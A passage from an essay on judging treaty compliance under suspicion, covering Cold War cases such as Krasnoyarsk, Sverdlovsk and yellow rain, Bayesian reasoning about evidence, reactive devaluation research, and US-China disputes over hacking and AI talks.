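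That October Reagan forwarded a harsher report by an outside advisory committee without endorsing it. He had held it for ten months, according to Time's *A report on arms infractions*, which adds that the Arms Control Association dismissed its findings as "largely stale claims". Among other violations, the committee accused Moscow of breaking a 1936 convention on the Turkish straits, which the United States had never signed.

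In his February 1985 report (Reagan Library, 1985), Reagan dropped the word "almost" and called the radar a violation. He also found that the Soviet Union was complying with the SALT I rules on reusing dismantled missile sites and converting old submarines, but few people noticed this finding, as Jervis would have expected.

Moscow formally protested that month and accused Washington of trying to "poison the atmosphere" before new arms talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985). When a third report, with nine charges, came out in December, the news agency Tass called it a fresh "anti-Soviet song and dance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. ‘Song, Dance’*. These replies addressed American motives and gave no information about the radar or the missiles.

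The Soviet government made its own charges. Within days of the first American report, it handed the State Department a list that included the shelters over Minuteman silos, American nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, and the new American missiles in Western Europe, which it said evaded SALT II. It also complained that Washington was publicising matters that the Standing Consultative Commission was supposed to keep private. Later it concentrated on the modern radars the United States was installing at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England.

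The Soviet complaint about Thule and Fylingdales had some merit. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's own territory, and neither site is in the United States. Washington answered that it was modernising stations built before 1972. Some American arms control lawyers found this unconvincing. In June 1985 Moscow also accused Washington of "crawling" out of SALT II, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. Reagan abandoned the SALT II limits eleven months later.

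### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

American satellites photographed the radar in the summer of 1983, and the news was public within weeks. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating*, published on 5 August 1983, already complained that the Reagan administration had been "strangely silent".

The treaty restricted such radars because they take years to build, longer than any other part of a missile defence. A large radar on the coast, facing outward, can warn of an attack but is exposed to one. A radar deep inland is easier to protect and could help to guide interceptors. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood some 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across thousands of kilometres of Siberia.

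Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking satellites, and the treaty allowed radars for that purpose anywhere. But it looked very like a Soviet station at Pechora, which Moscow openly said was for early warning, and its antenna faced the horizon, where missiles would appear, rather than the sky above. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that American officials considered it the most certain and flagrant Soviet violation in a decade. People who doubted most of Reagan's charges accepted this one. Thomas Longstreth of the Arms Control Association told Time that one had to separate the real issues from the "red herrings", and he counted the radar as a real issue.

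Soviet conduct after the charge also looked bad. In October 1985 Moscow offered to stop building the radar if the United States gave up its plans for Thule and Fylingdales, an odd demand if the radar was a lawful satellite tracker. In 1987 it let three members of Congress tour the unfinished station. In 1988 Gorbachev offered to turn it into an international centre for space research, but according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Washington held that handing it to scientists would not be enough. That December Reagan told Congress that the United States could not conclude new strategic arms agreements until Moscow dismantled the radar. He added that the two governments had settled, or were settling, the Soviet violations of the INF Treaty (Reagan Library, 1988).

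In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar without conditions. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that the station openly violated the ABM Treaty, and compared its size to that of the Egyptian pyramids. Former Soviet officials have since said that the planners knew they were breaking the rules, but that a lawful site in the far north would have cost much more.

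The accusers were right about the breach and about the bad faith, since Soviet officials didn't believe their own interpretation about satellites. They were less right about the purpose, because the administration feared that Moscow was preparing a nationwide missile defence, whereas Soviet planners seem mainly to have wanted to close a gap in their early-warning network cheaply.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

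In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax. At least 66 died. In March 1980 Washington asked Moscow whether an accident at a military laboratory in the city had caused the outbreak. Soviet officials blamed illegally sold meat from infected animals.

The Soviet explanation was believable because anthrax was common among livestock in the region, and people do catch it from meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, thought it plausible. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented their evidence in the United States and impressed many of the American scientists who heard them.

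Knowing how the victims had caught the disease and where they had been at the time would have settled the matter, but Moscow controlled the evidence. The KGB took the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples from the autopsies. They published their findings in 1993, and the damage in the victims' chests showed that they had inhaled the spores. Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and went house to house with lists of the dead. His team reported in *Science* in 1994 that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military compound. Animals had died farther out along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction on 2 April 1979.

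The map proved that the spores had come from the laboratory, but not what the laboratory was for. The Biological Weapons Convention lets a country keep small quantities of germs for protective research, and a defensive laboratory can also leak. The proof of a weapons programme came from people who had worked in it, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989. In May 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly acknowledged that military work had caused the outbreak. The programme is the clearest case of bad faith in the Soviet record. Moscow had set up Biopreparat, the civilian front for much of the work, at about the time it signed the ban.

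Some people at Biopreparat thought the Americans were also cheating. Ken Alibek, its deputy director, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the American renunciation of biological weapons was a trick, and changed his mind only when he toured the old American sites in December 1991. The ban on those weapons had no inspections that might have corrected him earlier. His account doesn't excuse Moscow, but it suggests that a country's belief that its rival is cheating can help lead it to cheat.

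### Yellow rain

Hmong refugees from Laos told American officials in the late 1970s that aircraft had sprayed their villages with a yellow substance and that people had fallen ill and died. In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence. A laboratory in Minnesota had found trichothecenes, which are poisons made by fungi, on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. The US government said the Soviet Union had supplied them.

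Other scientists then looked at the yellow spots under a microscope and found that they consisted mostly of pollen. The grains were hollow, as if something had digested the contents. Meselson and the bee researcher Thomas Seeley proposed that the pollen came from wild Asian honeybees, which leave their nests in swarms to defecate in flight. In Thailand in 1984, the two men stood under such a shower from bees flying so high that they were hard to see. Chinese scientists had reached the same conclusion in the 1970s about yellow drops that fell on villages in Jiangsu.

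American officials suggested that the Soviets had mixed the pollen into the poison on purpose, so that the dried dust would lodge in people's lungs. Once an accuser explains contrary evidence this way, it is hard to imagine what could change his mind. An American army laboratory tested dozens of further samples without confirming the poison, and British government scientists found pollen and no toxins. The Hmong certainly suffered a brutal war, but the physical evidence against Moscow has largely collapsed. The United States has never withdrawn the charge, and a few researchers still argue that the refugees' accounts and illnesses point to some kind of chemical attack.

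Soviet scientists told the United Nations that the poisons came from fungi on a grass that had spread because of American defoliants in Vietnam. This explanation was also wrong, and it sounded like an excuse. An innocent government may not know the true explanation, so a bad explanation is only weak evidence of guilt.

Meselson brought the same intelligence and sympathies to the Sverdlovsk and yellow rain charges. He doubted both, and was wrong about Sverdlovsk but right about yellow rain.

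### What a suspicious sign is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, explains why people with the same photographs came to different conclusions. The result depends on three numbers: how likely the observer thought cheating was beforehand, how often the sign appears when a country is cheating, and how often it appears when the country is complying.

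Suppose a certain sign appears in 80 percent of cases of cheating and 20 percent of cases of compliance. If an observer initially puts the chance of cheating at 5 percent, then 50 of 1,000 similar cases would involve cheating and 950 would not. The sign would appear in 40 of the 50 and 190 of the 950, so seeing it should raise the observer's estimate to 40 in 230, or about 17 percent. An observer who starts at 50 percent would expect 500 cases of each kind, with the sign in 400 of the cheating cases and 100 of the others, so seeing it should raise that observer's estimate to 80 percent.

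| Suspicion beforehand | After a sign with 20 percent false alarms | After a sign with 2 percent false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 17 percent | 68 percent |
| 50 percent | 80 percent | 98 percent |

After the first sign, one observer will call the other naive and be called paranoid in return, though both have reasoned correctly. After the second, both think cheating more likely than not. Detecting more of the cheating would not produce the same agreement. If the first sign appeared in every case of cheating but its false alarm rate stayed at 20 percent, the trusting observer would still put the chance of cheating at only 21 percent. Governments that want to convince doubters should therefore reduce false alarms.

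The Krasnoyarsk radar persuaded people like Longstreth because a country has very little innocent reason to put that kind of radar in that place. An anthrax outbreak in a farming region fairly often has an innocent cause, so opinion on Sverdlovsk followed people's earlier opinions of Moscow until the evidence improved. Yellow spots fall on leaves wherever the bees live, with or without a war, and a sign that is equally common in both cases should not change anyone's opinion.

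The rule also shows how a list of charges can mislead. Two independent signs of the weaker kind would take the trusting observer from 5 to 46 percent, and three would take him to 77. But if all three depend on the same mistake, the second and third add nothing. Hundreds of seismic readings put through the same wrong formula therefore amounted to little more than one sign. The 1984 fact sheet described an "expanding pattern" of violations or possible violations. An official who uses his suspicion about the toxins as evidence about the tests, and his suspicion about the tests as evidence about the toxins, is counting the same suspicion twice.

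Analysts have to guess the 80 and the 20, because the Cold War produced only a handful of cases. The guess is still worth making, because making it requires them to ask how often they would see the same evidence if the other side were innocent. Nobody seems to have asked that about yellow spots before Haig's speech.

### The same offer from two presidents

Suspicion also affects how people judge a rival's proposals. In the 1980s the psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger and their colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for drastic nuclear cuts by both superpowers. Some heard that it came from Reagan, some from unnamed policy analysts and some from Gorbachev. In the Reagan group, 90 percent thought the plan fair or favourable to the United States, compared with 80 percent in the analysts group and 44 percent in the Gorbachev group. Most of the gap therefore came from distrust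 of Gorbachev rather than trust in Reagan. Ross calls this tendency reactive devaluation (*Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, 1995).

Distrusting a proposal because a rival made it can be reasonable. A layperson cannot work out the military effect of an arms cut, and can sensibly assume that Gorbachev would not propose one that hurt his own country. But the cut must be bad for Washington only if anything good for Moscow is, and an arms agreement that both sides would sign has to be good for both. Experts who can check the terms should pay less attention to who wrote them.

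Committees do not seem to correct the problem. In three large group experiments published in 2022, Joshua Kertzer of Harvard and three colleagues found that groups were as prone to reactive devaluation as individuals. In a 2025 experiment by Carly Wayne, Kertzer and others, groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less when new information arrived. An interagency review of a rival's conduct may therefore make a first impression firmer but no more accurate.

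The usual advice is to imagine the situation as the other side sees it. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this in parallel survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics, published in 2024. They were studying the security dilemma, in which two states with benign intentions end up in conflict because each wrongly distrusts the other. Respondents considered an action in the rivalry, some of them after being asked to take the other country's perspective. In both countries, people tended to treat their own side's moves as defensive without seeing how those moves looked from abroad, and this tendency was stronger among the Chinese respondents.

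Taking the other side's perspective changed people's policy preferences, often toward escalation. The effect depended on what they already believed about the other country. Someone who thinks Beijing wants to dominate Asia and tries hard to think like Beijing will imagine a planner working on how to dominate Asia.

Quek and Mark Bell tested other remedies in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (2025), using surveys in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. They reminded respondents of things that should, in theory, calm people down, including trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons and the other side's own sense of threat. None of these reminders easily made respondents feel less threatened.

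One explanation is that people are bad at guessing the reasons behind views they don't share. In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) divided 839 Americans into two groups. One group explained why climate change or illegal immigration worried them, and the other guessed their reasons. The guessers were judging fellow Americans who were not trying to deceive them. Those who shared the worry guessed fairly well, but those who did not did no better than chance, although their wrong answers suggested that they had been trying.

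All these experiments used members of the public. Experienced diplomats might do better, but Kertzer analysed 162 experimental treatments tried on both political elites and ordinary citizens and concluded that scholars exaggerate the difference between the two groups. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a study for the US Army War College, Abbe (2026) recommends that officials seek the rival's view instead of relying on imagining it. They have to collect information that could prove them wrong, which in the Sverdlovsk case meant going door to door with a list of names.

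### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

The United States and China have already had one such quarrel over hacking. On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking with the intent of giving its own companies an advantage. They signed no treaty, but each government published the commitment in its own list of results, as both did with the AI dialogue eleven years later.

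The pledge did not cover ordinary spying, a distinction American officials had insisted on. They held that a government may steal the plans of a fighter aircraft to defend itself, but not the plans of a washing machine to help a manufacturer. The two kinds of theft can look the same, because only the people who ordered a theft know its purpose. If hackers copy the design of a jet engine, for example, the engine might go into a bomber or an airliner, and the company that builds both may belong to the state.

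At first the pledge seemed to work, but the fall in Chinese break-ins had begun in the middle of 2014, more than a year before it. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published a study of 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it linked to China. The number of networks where it saw such groups active had fallen from about sixty a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, American indictments of Chinese officers and public exposure had all contributed.

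The figures also count only the break-ins that FireEye detected. Suppose detected break-ins had a 90 percent chance of falling if Beijing kept its promise, and a 60 percent chance if it moved the work to more skilful hackers. An observer who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should, after seeing a fall, raise the probability that Beijing kept its promise only from 50 to 60 percent. Something like the second explanation did happen. Civilian intelligence officers, who were harder to catch, took over much of the work from soldiers.

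In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, though he thought attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015. On 20 December American prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with hacking technology companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said this broke the 2015 promise. China's Foreign Ministry replied the next day that Washington had fabricated the facts, and that the Chinese government had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets.

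The three questions proposed for judging such disputes help only partly here. The two published texts matched, so neither side invented its reading later. Early conduct was consistent with the promise but had other explanations. When Washington complained, Beijing denied everything and offered no information. That counts against Beijing, but less than it otherwise would, because the two governments had by then let their regular talks on the subject lapse. The hacking very probably happened. Whether it broke the promise depends on the intent, and an American court document cannot show why a ministry in Beijing wanted the files. A promise about the act, such as "no hacking of companies on this list", would have been easier to judge but much harder to negotiate.

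### What each side suspects over AI

American suspicion of China over AI starts with this history. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, written for the Heritage Foundation after the May summit, Harding (2026) found it ironic that Beijing had asked both sides to "honor our words" while it was stealing American intellectual property and smugglers were bringing American chips into China. He also noted that the American delegation had orders to throw away every gift before leaving China. On 21 July Bessent said the administration was finding evidence that Chinese AI models had been built on American ones, according to Asia Times (2026). American officials ask why a government that permits this would be honest about a dangerous model.

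Chinese suspicion starts with the chip controls. The United States stopped the most advanced chipmaking machines from reaching China in 2019, banned sales of the best AI chips in 2022 and has tightened the rules repeatedly since. Trump has said of AI that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win". Before the September summit, Asia Times collected commentary by Chinese writers who argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared it was losing its lead. One columnist, Chen Xia, expected the Americans to use the talks to write global rules that would hold other countries back permanently. These writers treated an American safety proposal much as the pedestrians had treated Gorbachev's proposal.

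Such accusations also have a Cold War precedent. *Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron, 2025) argues that in the START talks Washington used the language of "strategic stability" to tip the nuclear balance in its favour, by limiting the missiles in which the Soviet Union was strong and leaving American high technology alone. On this account, the Soviet complaint that arms control served American advantage was largely correct. A Chinese official who knows that history may well question the purpose of the same phrase in 2026.

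Each government also thinks the other recently broke its word. In September 2025, two weeks after trade talks in Madrid, the US Commerce Department extended its export controls to thousands of subsidiaries of companies already on its lists. Beijing called this a betrayal of the talks and announced broad controls on rare earths, minerals that the electronics industry needs. Washington in turn accused Beijing of breaking the truce. A few weeks later, the two sides suspended both measures for a year. The chip rules that Washington announced just before the Shenzhen summit fit the same pattern. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the rules to test the truce again.

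Very little of this is evidence that either government means to break its promises on AI safety. The AI statements of 2024 and 2026 don't mention chips. Smuggling chips breaks American law, and copying a model's answers to train another breaks its maker's terms of use. Neither breaks an agreement with Beijing unless the Chinese government knowingly supports it, in which case the 2015 pledge might apply. A country competing hard would do most of these things whether or not it intended to warn its rival about an escaped model.

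The 2015 case and the quarrels over the trade truce carry more weight because they concerned promises. They give reason to distrust promises about intent and promises that leave room for a surprise measure. They do not show that the two governments would ignore a clear duty that served them both. If Cameron is right, Washington entered START seeking an advantage and got one, yet it still let Russian inspectors count its warheads for the fifteen years the treaty was in force.
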